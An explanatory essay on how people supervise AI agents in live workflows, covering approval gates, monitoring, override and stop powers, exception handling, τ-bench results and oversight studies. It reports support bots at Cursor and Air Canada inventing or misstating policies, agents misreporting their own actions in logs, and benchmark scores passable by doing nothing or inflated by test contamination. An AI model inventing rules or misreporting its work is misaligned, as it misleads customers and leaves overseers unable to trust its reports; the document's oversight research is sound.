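# How people supervise AI agents in live workflows: overriding, escalating and stopping

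## The people, the agent and the path an exception takes

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund, change a customer's record or run a command on a server. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which generates text and, in an agent, also generates the instructions that operate other software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works towards a goal through steps that nobody has written out for it.

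Organisations that put agents into live workflows, where the customers, records and money are real, also assign people to watch, check and correct the agents. These people are still needed when an agent has been tested before release. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent may take, so someone has to judge its conduct while it runs. Their examples of failures include unauthorised payments and silent changes to files.

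*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the agent makes most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, high-risk cases and matters of judgement. An exception here is a case where the agent's output conflicts with policy or policy gives no acceptable answer. Exceptions can be common. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied order fulfilment in a large company long before AI agents and found that staff routinely corrected the computer's choice of factory. Such exceptions first reach frontline workers, who have limited authority and no specialist role.

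In an invented case, a retailer lets an agent answer refund requests under a rule that allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks on day 33, and the agent refuses. But the parcel arrived a week late, and without that week the request would fall on day 26. The rule has no clause about late parcels, so the agent has applied it as written, but few shop managers would want to defend the refusal.

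### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can supervise the agent before, during or after it acts. With approval before an action, the agent prepares the refusal and waits at an approval gate until a worker accepts or rejects it. With monitoring, the agent sends refusals on its own while a supervisor watches the decisions and can step in. With review afterwards, someone reads last week's refusals in the log, days after customers received them.

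Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a good test for telling approval from monitoring, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. An approval gate holds the decision back until the person acts, whereas monitoring lets it go out unless the person diverts it. They point out that a well-known scale of automation treats "acts if the human approves" and "gives the human a limited time to veto" as neighbouring steps, although the person's role is different in kind. If half the staff at a returns desk are ill, an approval gate creates a backlog, while a veto window lets refusals go out that nobody has read.

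In monitoring, unlike review, the person can act before the output takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass. If the retailer holds all refusals until a worker reads them in the evening, the worker can still prevent a bad one. Once a refusal has reached the customer, a reviewer can at most reverse it and improve how the agent handles later cases. Some actions can't be reversed. If the agent asks about such an action only after committing it, the question may look like an approval gate, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the person is only being notified and has no control.

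Review afterwards has its own weakness, because reviewers may be unable to tell whether their corrections matter. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked how an AI learning assistant had dealt with 159 statistics students. The tutors read anonymised conversations and commented on at least five a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments before students met a changed assistant, so the comments went into the system only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. New interface features helped with the monotony but not with this doubt, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between a correction and the system's later behaviour. The researchers acknowledge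 that eight tutors on one course is a small sample, but the same problem could plausibly arise elsewhere, for example at a retailer that files its reviewers' notes and never acts on them.

Most deployments mix these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool, and describes agents that run alone until a risk signal makes them stop and ask. Our retailer might let the agent pay small refunds on its own but hold large ones for a worker. Many organisations also expect the mix to change over time. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) mostly start with approval and expect to move towards monitoring as their confidence grows. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, describes the same plan for its internal agents in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop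 shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. These are plans, and they don't show how many errors people still notice after the move.

Requiring approval is not automatically safer either. A worker who approves every refusal without reading it supervises nothing, even though the process needs her click. Baum and Laux go further and define human oversight so that approving never counts as overseeing, because the process cannot run without the approver. That seems too narrow for everyday use, since a worker who reads each refusal and rejects the bad ones reduces harm. Their practical point still holds that a log full of approvals is evidence only that somebody clicked.

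### From detection to a change of rule

Someone or something has to notice an exception before anyone can deal with it. In the refund case, the agent might flag its own refusal as doubtful. An automated check might compare the carrier's delivery date with the date of purchase; Hodjat describes a version in which one agent examines another's work and calls in a person for a particular transaction. A worker might spot the late delivery while reading the conversation. If none of these happens, the mistake is corrected only if the customer writes back to complain. Relying on complaints is cheap for the retailer, but customers who don't complain lose their money.

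Next, the worker has to find out why the agent refused. If the agent misread a date, it needs correcting. If it never had access to the carrier's record, it needs a connection to the carrier's data. If it had every fact but applied a rule that fits late parcels badly, as happened here, someone has to make a decision about the policy. The worker sees the same message in all three cases, so to tell them apart she needs the trace, which is the ordered record of what the agent read, did and changed.

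Somebody with decision authority must then decide. Decision authority is the recognised right to settle the case and have the decision carried out. Suppose a team leader has this authority and grants the refund.

To complete the repair, the worker has to correct the customer's record and tell her about the new decision, as well as make the payment. Somebody should also look for other customers whose parcels came late that week. Strong and Miller warn that handling exceptions can introduce new errors, and they cite earlier research on engineers who learned to enter false parameters into a computer system to get correct results. Similarly, a worker at the returns desk might change the purchase date so that the refund goes through, leaving a false record that the agent may rely on next time.

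If the path ends at repair, the next late parcel will lead to the same refusal. Only the policy owner, the person entitled to change the rule, can prevent that, for instance by counting the 30 days from delivery. Strong and Miller describe how, when an organisation changes but the rules in its computers don't, workers build up their own routines for the growing number of cases that no longer fit.

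Even so, they do not recommend trying to eliminate every exception through redesign. Some arise because the computer system does not suit the work, and an organisation can prevent those by fixing the mismatch. Others arise because departments want different things. If the retailer's finance department wants a strict deadline and its customer service department wants goodwill, rewording the rule will not end the disagreement, and workers will go on settling cases between the two. When the policy owner does revise the rule, the revision is also a form of supervision, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory. A person sets limits on what the agent may do, looks at what it did, and then sets the limits again.

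### Override, escalation and stop

A worker who disagrees with the agent's refusal can override the refusal, pass the case to someone else or stop the agent. Each response changes something different and requires different permissions.

| Response | What it changes | What stays the same | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The output in one case: the refusal becomes a refund | The rule and the agent | A person with decision authority over that case |
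| Escalation | Who decides the case | The refusal, until the new person decides | Any worker who meets the case and lacks the authority or expertise to settle it |
| Stop | Whether an action, an agent or a whole deployment keeps running | Refusals that customers have already received | A person whom the organisation has authorised to halt that action, agent or deployment |

Confusing them causes problems. Escalating the refund case may clear it from the worker's queue, but the customer still hasn't been helped. Overriding the refusal helps that customer but leaves the rule unchanged, so the policy owner should be told about repeated identical overrides. An override may also be a mistake. If the parcel had arrived on time and the worker believed the customer's claim that it hadn't, the refund would be a false override, which replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

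Stopping the agent doesn't repair anything, and it can leave work half done, such as a refund that the agent has approved but not paid, or a return label for an order that the system has already closed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore says that the person must be able to pause the agent, withdraw its credentials and restore a safe state, in which the halted process can wait without doing further harm. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that a named person needs the authority to call a halt and must be able to use it without penalty, because otherwise nobody will.

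### What the worker needs in order to be effective

A retailer can set up all of this without benefiting from it. The European Union's AI Act requires "effective" oversight of high-risk systems, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, tried to establish what that word should mean. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person serves that purpose if and only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail at the returns desk.

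- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the worker sees that the refusal is unfair, but the refund button goes grey after day 30 and her messages to the team leader land in a mailbox that nobody opens. She can only watch. Sterz and colleagues call choices of the second sort "pseudo-options": they look like influence and have none.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including which actions are open to her and what they would do. If the screen gives the purchase date and the agent's reason but leaves out the carrier's record, a careful worker will confirm the refusal, and on what she knows she will be right to.
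- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping her attention on the work. Here the delivery date is on the screen, and the worker, exhausted at the end of a long shift of near-identical refusals, looks straight past it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the decision affects. A worker whose bonus shrinks with every refund has a reason to leave the refusal alone. So does one who must file a report after each override and doubts that her explanation will satisfy anyone; Sterz and colleagues mention this side effect of accountability themselves.

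On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A retailer that blames the worker with the grey button is therefore blaming someone who could not have acted otherwise. The definition deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool demand different amounts. This makes it more useful for finding what is missing than for judging whether oversight is sufficient. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, though motivating work makes good ones more likely.

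Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, particularly strains people's knowledge and attention. Carelessness only partly explains it. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely when a system performs well, because people can then reasonably turn to other work, and a long stretch without bad consequences teaches them to check less. Reviewers therefore become more likely to miss the day-33 case when an agent is right about nearly every refund. Organisations should measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch instead of assuming the number.

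Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the wider problem four decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. The operator must monitor the system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over demands more skill than normal running, but the operator's skill fades because the machine now does the normal running. The more experienced colleague is out of practice too. Bainbridge also cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Her evidence came from process plants and flight decks, and a returns desk is more forgiving than either. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, nonetheless described the same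 pattern in call centres to TechTarget, though without figures. AI agents take over the junior work in which people used to learn what they need for the hard cases. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. One of her remedies was to give operators a short spell of manual control in every shift. At the returns desk, that would mean workers settling some ordinary refunds by hand, although the retailer bought the agent to save that labour.

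## When an agent's output conflicts with policy

Whether a case is an exception depends on what "policy" and "an acceptable answer" mean. Policy here means the rules the organisation has in force, whether or not anyone has given them to the agent. An answer is acceptable if the policy owner would stand by it after seeing the whole case. A complaint alone therefore doesn't make a case an exception. If a parcel came on time and the customer forgot about it until day 45, the refusal is right, however often he writes back. A low-confidence flag from the agent doesn't make a case an exception either, though it is a good reason to check the case.

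Exceptions can call for a correction, discretion or a change of rule. A correction brings the output back into line with a rule that nobody disputes. Discretion is a person's judgement about one case that the rules settle badly or not at all. A change of rule affects every later case, and only the policy owner can make it. If a developer "corrects" an agent for applying a bad rule as written, the rule stays in place and the agent becomes harder to predict.

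### Five kinds of exception

In the simplest kind of conflict, the agent breaks a clear rule. Suppose it pays a refund on day 45, well past the retailer's limit, for no reason anyone can find. The error needs correcting, and the supervisor only has to decide whether to ask the customer, who did nothing wrong, for the money back. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated test of customer-service agents, describes an agent that could use its exchange tool only once per order and had instructions to collect all the items first. It exchanged one of two items straight away, so the customer could not exchange the other.

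In the day-33 refusal, by contrast, the agent followed a rule and produced a result that nobody intended. The remedy is to make an exception for this customer, and to change the rule if parcels keep arriving late.

Sometimes two rules conflict. Suppose the retailer's policy bars returns of sale items but also promises a refund on anything faulty, and a customer bought a faulty kettle in the sale. The agent breaks a rule whether it grants or refuses the refund. A person has to decide for this customer, but relying on individual judgment every time would treat customers with the same problem differently, so the lasting remedy is to change the policy to state which rule takes precedence.

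In other cases the policy doesn't cover the situation. The retailer sends refunds to the card the customer paid with, but this customer has closed the account. A worker then uses discretion, perhaps by offering store credit. Twenty such cases in a month would probably justify adding a clause to the policy, though a single one doesn't.

Finally, the agent may state a rule that does not exist, for instance that the retailer accepts returns only in the original box. Somebody must correct the statement and look for other customers who received it. A correction may not be enough for a customer who has already acted on the rule, for example by giving away a kettle because he no longer had the box. Compensating him is a matter of discretion.

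Some cases don't fit neatly into one of these kinds. Suppose the agent finds the carrier's record by itself and pays the day-33 customer. It has broken a clear rule, but most shop managers would like the result. Reversing the payment would repeat the unfairness, while ignoring it would let the agent decide what the policy is. It is probably best to let the refund stand, tell the policy owner and find out what else the agent has been granting. Or suppose a customer asks for a refund at ten past midnight by the shop's clock, when it is still day 30 where she lives, and the agent refuses. Readers will disagree about whether the agent broke the rule or applied it. Since the rule doesn't specify whose clock counts, it is simplest to treat this as a case with no rule and ask the policy owner to decide.

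An exception is foreseeable if the process owner could have listed it in advance from past cases. Late parcels are foreseeable for any retailer that has shipped parcels for a year. A carrier fault that marks undelivered parcels as delivered might not be foreseeable the first time, but it is the second time if somebody recorded the first. A retailer that keeps no record of its overrides will therefore keep being surprised by the same cases. Rules that an agent invents are harder to classify, because a retailer can expect some but can hardly list them in advance.

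### Two invented policies

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's coding assistant, found that switching devices logged them out. An email from "Sam" told those who contacted customer support that this was expected under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam was a bot and there was no new policy. According to eWeek, the email presented a limit of one device per subscription as a security feature. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. The invented policy had given customers a reason to stop reporting a real fault. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, though neither Goldman nor the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* gives a number.

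An older case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is much better documented because it reached the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved travellers. Its chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel.

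Moffatt paid $794.98 for the outward flight and, a few days later, $845.38 for the return. An employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned whether travellers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent the following months emailing the airline. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which they had relied on. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

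The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

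This was one small claim, and Air Canada weakened its defence by relying on contract terms that it never produced. The decision also doesn't establish what caused the error, because the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Editing a script would fix a wrong rule that someone had typed into it, but a language model that generated the rule might generate another. Neither Sam nor the airline's chatbot is known to have acted through tools. An agent that could issue refunds might have paid Moffatt under the wrong rule, and the airline would then have discovered the problem in its accounts.

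### How the τ-bench family tests policy-following

Researchers at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, built τ-bench to measure how reliably an agent follows written policy. The agent receives the policy of a fictional shop or airline and tools for reading and changing its database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. One customer, for example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the single correct final state and the agent's messages contain any required facts, such as the amount saved.

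An agent may handle a request correctly once and fail on the same request the next time, so Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 3/6 or 50%, and pass^4 is zero.

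GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 tests, passed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the success rate would have fallen further, to about 2%, so the failures must have clustered in particular tasks. This is encouraging for retailers, because they can find those tasks by running past cases repeatedly before customers use the agent.

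Those scores are now out of date. A later version, τ²-bench, lets the customer use tools too and, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), adds 114 technical-support tasks for a telecoms company. LLM Stats, which tracks scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecoms tasks (*Tau2 Telecom*) and 91.9% on the retail tasks (*Tau2 Retail*).

The banking version is harder because the agent receives no business rules at the start and must search for them (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the rules of an invented bank over 698 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. The best model passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a single attempt, and no model passed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. Even when the researchers gave the agent the right documents,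 the best result was 39.7%, so search was only part of the difficulty. The newest figures come from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. That is a large improvement within a year, but the leaderboard does not show how often a model passes the same task repeatedly.

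In September 2026 Artificial Analysis also replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA. According to an announcement reposted by The Code, the new test has 657 workflows across simulated business applications, in which agents must complete tasks while following business rules.

Even a perfect score on τ-bench would be little evidence of how an agent handles most of the exceptions described above. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until the policy allowed only one outcome, and Shi and colleagues checked that their tasks did not conflict. This makes scoring objective, but it also removes cases in which two rules conflict or no rule applies. An agent can also pass by following the policy to a result that nobody intended. Under the airline's policy, a passenger whose mother dies two days after she books an uninsured economy ticket can't cancel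 it, so an agent that refused her would pass.

Checking the database can also miss policy violations. *τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent could process a return without the confirmation that the policy requires and still pass. The check for required facts doesn't penalise false ones, so an agent could invent a login policy, as Sam did, and pass if the database ended up right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks, because the right response to many requests is to leave the database alone. Passing also doesn't prove that an agent used the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its success came from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules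 are more arbitrary, the same change cut its score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

The test also measures little about how well agents hand cases to people. Under the policies, the agent must transfer a customer to a person if and only if the request is beyond what the agent can do, and must refuse anything against policy. But the transfer tool doesn't write to the database, so when the correct outcome is an unchanged database, the original check can't tell a sensible transfer from a needless one. No simulated worker receives the case, either. The customers are simulated, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that people and simulated customers behave differently on 165 of these tasks. Leaderboard results also need some care, since the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because its worked demonstrations contained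 examples from the test.

### Should every foreseeable exception become a rule?

If agents keep getting better at following rules, an organisation might hope to write down every foreseeable exception and do without people. The argument needs four premises:

1. The policy owner can list the foreseeable exceptions.
2. For each one, she can decide in advance what should happen.
3. The agent will apply her decision at least as reliably as a worker would.
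4. The exceptions she did not foresee are so rare or so harmless that the agent can handle them badly without much loss.

A written exception treats customers alike, however well they argue and whoever is on shift. It applies at any hour and keeps routine cases out of specialists' queues. If a retailer keeps refusing late-parcel refunds and making a worker reverse each refusal, it wastes the worker's time.

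However, the list is likely to be incomplete, because some rules are known only to the people who run the process. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests how well a developer can build a service agent. In some of its tasks, a simulated client holds part of the requirements, and the developer can recover them only by interviewing the client. The list can start incomplete and grow as each surprise becomes a new entry, which works well for exceptions that recur. But a person still has to notice each surprise and decide it the first time. The new entry also doesn't help the first customer, who may have lost more than the price of a kettle.

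Rules also interact. Twenty rules make 190 pairs that could conflict, and forty make 780. The airline policy in τ-bench forbids changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets any passenger pay to move to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. A basic economy passenger could therefore upgrade first and then change the flight. This could be a loophole or a fair way to sell flexibility, and the policy doesn't give the reason for the ban. The best defence of relying on written rules is to test them before use. Shi and colleagues kept their bank's products and the products' features in a structured database, which let them check new tasks for conflicts automatically. A retailer could do something similar and catch many contradictions, but the check wouldn't show which rule should take priority, or flag rules that are consistent but together produce a result nobody wants.

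The premise about reliability could change fastest. A score of about 51% on banking tasks is far too low for unsupervised work, while 99% on telecoms support might be enough where mistakes do little harm. Retailers also don't have to rely on the agent to interpret the policy. In τ-bench, the software enforces some restrictions, so a payment with an unknown card fails. A retailer could enforce a date limit in the same way, though it would struggle to write code that checks whether the customer damaged the item himself.

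The objection about discretion is harder to answer with better technology. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He argued that they need discretion because people's situations are too varied and complicated for a set of instructions to cover, and because the public wants compassion in special circumstances as well as impartiality. He added that their many small decisions add up to the policy people experience. On this view, a welfare office that abolished discretion would fail at part of its purpose.

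Lipsky didn't think discretion always worked well. He described workers with too little time for their cases who rationed their help, relied on stereotypes and favoured the clients most likely to succeed. A defender of rules can fairly use this against him, since a fixed exception may treat bereaved customers more kindly than a tired worker would. The defender can also point out that a shop owes its customers less than a welfare office owes its claimants, and that a customer can usually go elsewhere.

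Another reply is to write compassion into the rules, with a clause that allows late refunds "for good reason". Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good reason, and if the agent decides, the organisation has only handed its discretion to the agent. That may be acceptable for a kettle, but many organisations will hesitate over larger matters. Dan Leiva told TechTarget that some decisions follow fixed rules, some need a person to review an exception flagged by the agent, and some are legal, regulatory or ethical matters where a person must make the final decision. An organisation can foresee a case of this last kind and still want a person to decide it.

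The argument therefore supports turning a foreseeable exception into a rule only when the case recurs, the agent can check the relevant facts in a record, and the policy owner is content with the same answer every time. Late parcels meet all three conditions, but the case of a customer who missed the deadline because her husband was dying does not reliably meet any of them, even though every shop can expect such a case eventually.

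### Exceptions decided in advance

A policy can decide exceptions in advance by granting them, refusing them or sending them to a person. Under the airline policy in τ-bench, certain passengers who complain about a cancelled flight get a certificate worth $100 per traveller, but only if they ask for compensation. If passengers have already flown part of a trip, the agent transfers them to a person. The policy also prohibits any change in the number of passengers on a booking and states that even a human employee can't help with that, which avoids a pointless transfer.

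The invented retailer could use the same approach. The amounts below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that a worker authorized to settle the case is available.

| Case at the refund desk | What the agent checks | Decision made in advance | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrived late | Carrier's delivery date | Count the 30 days from delivery | The carrier has no record, or the customer disputes it |
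| A sale item is faulty | Order type and fault report | Refund, because the fault rule outranks the sale rule | The customer may have caused the damage |
| The original card account is closed | Failed payment | Offer store credit | The customer declines the credit |
| The agent misstated the refund policy | Record of the conversation | Honour the statement up to $100 and report the error | The amount is higher, or other customers received the same statement |
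| The customer simply forgot the deadline | Purchase and delivery dates | Refuse and explain the rule | The customer gives a new fact that could change the answer |
| Illness or a death delayed the request | Nothing beyond the request itself | Pass the case to a worker without asking for proof | Always |

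## Seeing what the agent did

When the refused customer's case reaches a worker, she can most easily see the agent's last message. To judge the refusal, she also has to know what the agent read before sending it. An agent that relied on the carrier's record had better grounds than one that took the delivery date from the customer's email. She also needs the version of the rule that the agent applied, because the retailer may have changed its policy recently.

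People can easily overlook the permission behind an agent's action. The agent may have a standing permission, such as being allowed to pay refunds below a set limit on its own, or a particular person may have approved the action. If the retailer lets the agent work through a team leader's account, the agent's refunds will appear under her name in the payment system, and a colleague who finds a strange one will ask the wrong person.

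The worker also needs to know everything the agent changed. Along with refusing the refund, it may have closed the case and cancelled the return label. If the worker reverses only the refusal, the customer has no way to send the kettle back. Some changes are harder to undo than others. The worker can issue a new label at any time, but may be able to recall a payment only until the bank settles it.

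These details matter even when the outcome looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that tested agents on recordings of fruit flies. One agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first thought the run had succeeded. Similarly, an agent might refund a customer for a late parcel only because the customer complained loudly. The refund would be correct, but a politer customer with the same problem would not get one.

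### Traces, summaries and explanations

A trace is a record that software writes as each step happens. A summary is a shortened version of the trace, written by a person, a program or a language model. An explanation is text that the agent generates about why it acted as it did. The three can look identical on a screen, where a line such as "Refused because the request came after day 30" could be any of them.

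A system log is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own explanation. If the order system logs that the agent opened the order at 10:41, the entry exists because the agent opened the order. When the agent explains its actions, the language model that may have made the mistake generates a plausible account, which may not match the steps the agent took. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can misreport their own actions. Passi and Singh conclude that asking an agent to narrate what it did is a poor substitute for a reliable record.

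The worker should therefore check the agent's explanation before relying on it. The explanation may be true, and it can tell her where to look. If it gives 5 September as the delivery date, she can open the carrier's record and see within seconds that the parcel came on the 12th. Claims about the agent's motives are harder to check, because no record shows whether it would have paid a more persistent customer. Developers can investigate that by running the case repeatedly with one detail changed, but the worker can settle the refund on the facts without waiting for them.

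Holding agents to this standard is fair because shops already apply it to people, who also misremember their reasons. Shops keep receipts and record who approved each refund so that they don't have to rely on explanations alone. An agent may also handle thousands of cases, so a misleading explanation can recur far more often than one clerk's mistake.

Traces often contain text that the agent generated. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser. One participant asked it to order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the log, which said the agent had put three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. It therefore helps to know which system wrote each entry. A payment provider's confirmation is better evidence that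 a customer received a refund than an agent's log entry reading "refund issued".

Summaries repeat these errors. In a second study, the same researchers wrote summaries by hand and marked a step as complete whenever the trace listed it as complete, even if the agent hadn't done it. This was a reasonable way to test summaries, since an automatic summary would usually have only the trace to work from, but it means a summary can match its trace and still be wrong about what happened.

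### Why a full log may not be enough

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. Mitchell and colleagues use the term only for the first two, but a supervisor who can't anticipate an agent's next actions won't know when to step in.

Suppose the refund log records a purchase on 1 September, delivery on 12 September, the 30-day rule and the refusal on 4 October. A supervisor who reads every line has perceived the facts. She understands them once she realises that the parcel was due on 5 September and that the week's delay pushed the request past the limit. She anticipates the problem if she also sees that the carrier delayed a whole lorryload, so the agent will probably refuse more customers in the coming days. She wouldn't find that conclusion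 in the log for this one case, however long it was.

Programmers can have full access to an agent's code and still leave defects in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants could read all the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had also warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They still fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 usable attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

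Some participants ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones 5.8, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. Knowledge of the work seemed to help more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are rough because they come from only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

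A refund is easier to check than a Python function, and workers at a returns desk know their policy well. But four of the six tasks contained a defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a worker whose agent is nearly always right. At the least, the results are a reason not to treat supervisors' reports that they feel well informed as evidence that they are.

### The school bus in Austin

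On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless vehicles from a distance, gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 3 March.

At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, the bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then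 drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

The account therefore establishes that the answer was wrong and that the car moved after receiving it, but not why the assistant answered "No" or how far the answer caused the car to move. The answer's effect also depends on how Waymo divides authority between the assistant and the car. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported for Reuters that Texas officials had counted at least 19 such violations since the start of the school year. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update, and said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding. Shepardson also wrote that the passing cars prompted the Waymo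 car's question, but the NTSB gives the order of events without saying what prompted the question.

The account also omits what the assistant could see. The NTSB had video evidence, and the bus carried external cameras, but footage of the street doesn't show which images reached Michigan, how clear or how old they were, or how long the assistant had to look at them. The account also omits whether the assistant could have answered "I can't tell". When the NTSB published the account, it was still investigating every aspect of the incident and had not determined a probable cause.

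Endsley's levels help separate three possible explanations, none of them confirmed. The assistant may not have seen the lights, perhaps because a passing car blocked the view. It may have seen them clearly but taken "active signals" to mean turn signals. Or it may have thought the question was only about labelling an object and not anticipated that the car would drive on. The first problem would call for better images and the second for a clearer question. For the third, Waymo could tell the assistant what the car will do after each answer. Until investigators know which of these happened, if any, it is too early to blame the assistant for carelessness.

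### What developers check

The assistant in Michigan had to answer a question that the car had generated. Software developers can usually open every file that a coding agent has changed, but many rely on something shorter. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

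Participants did much of their supervision before the agent started. They set limits on what it could touch, broke large tasks into small ones and drafted plans with it. They rarely watched it work, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest was probably because small tasks finish quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result. The researchers cite five participants who treated the agreed plan as a faithful proxy for the work. One of them looked at the plan and the outcome and said, "I don't care what it does in between."

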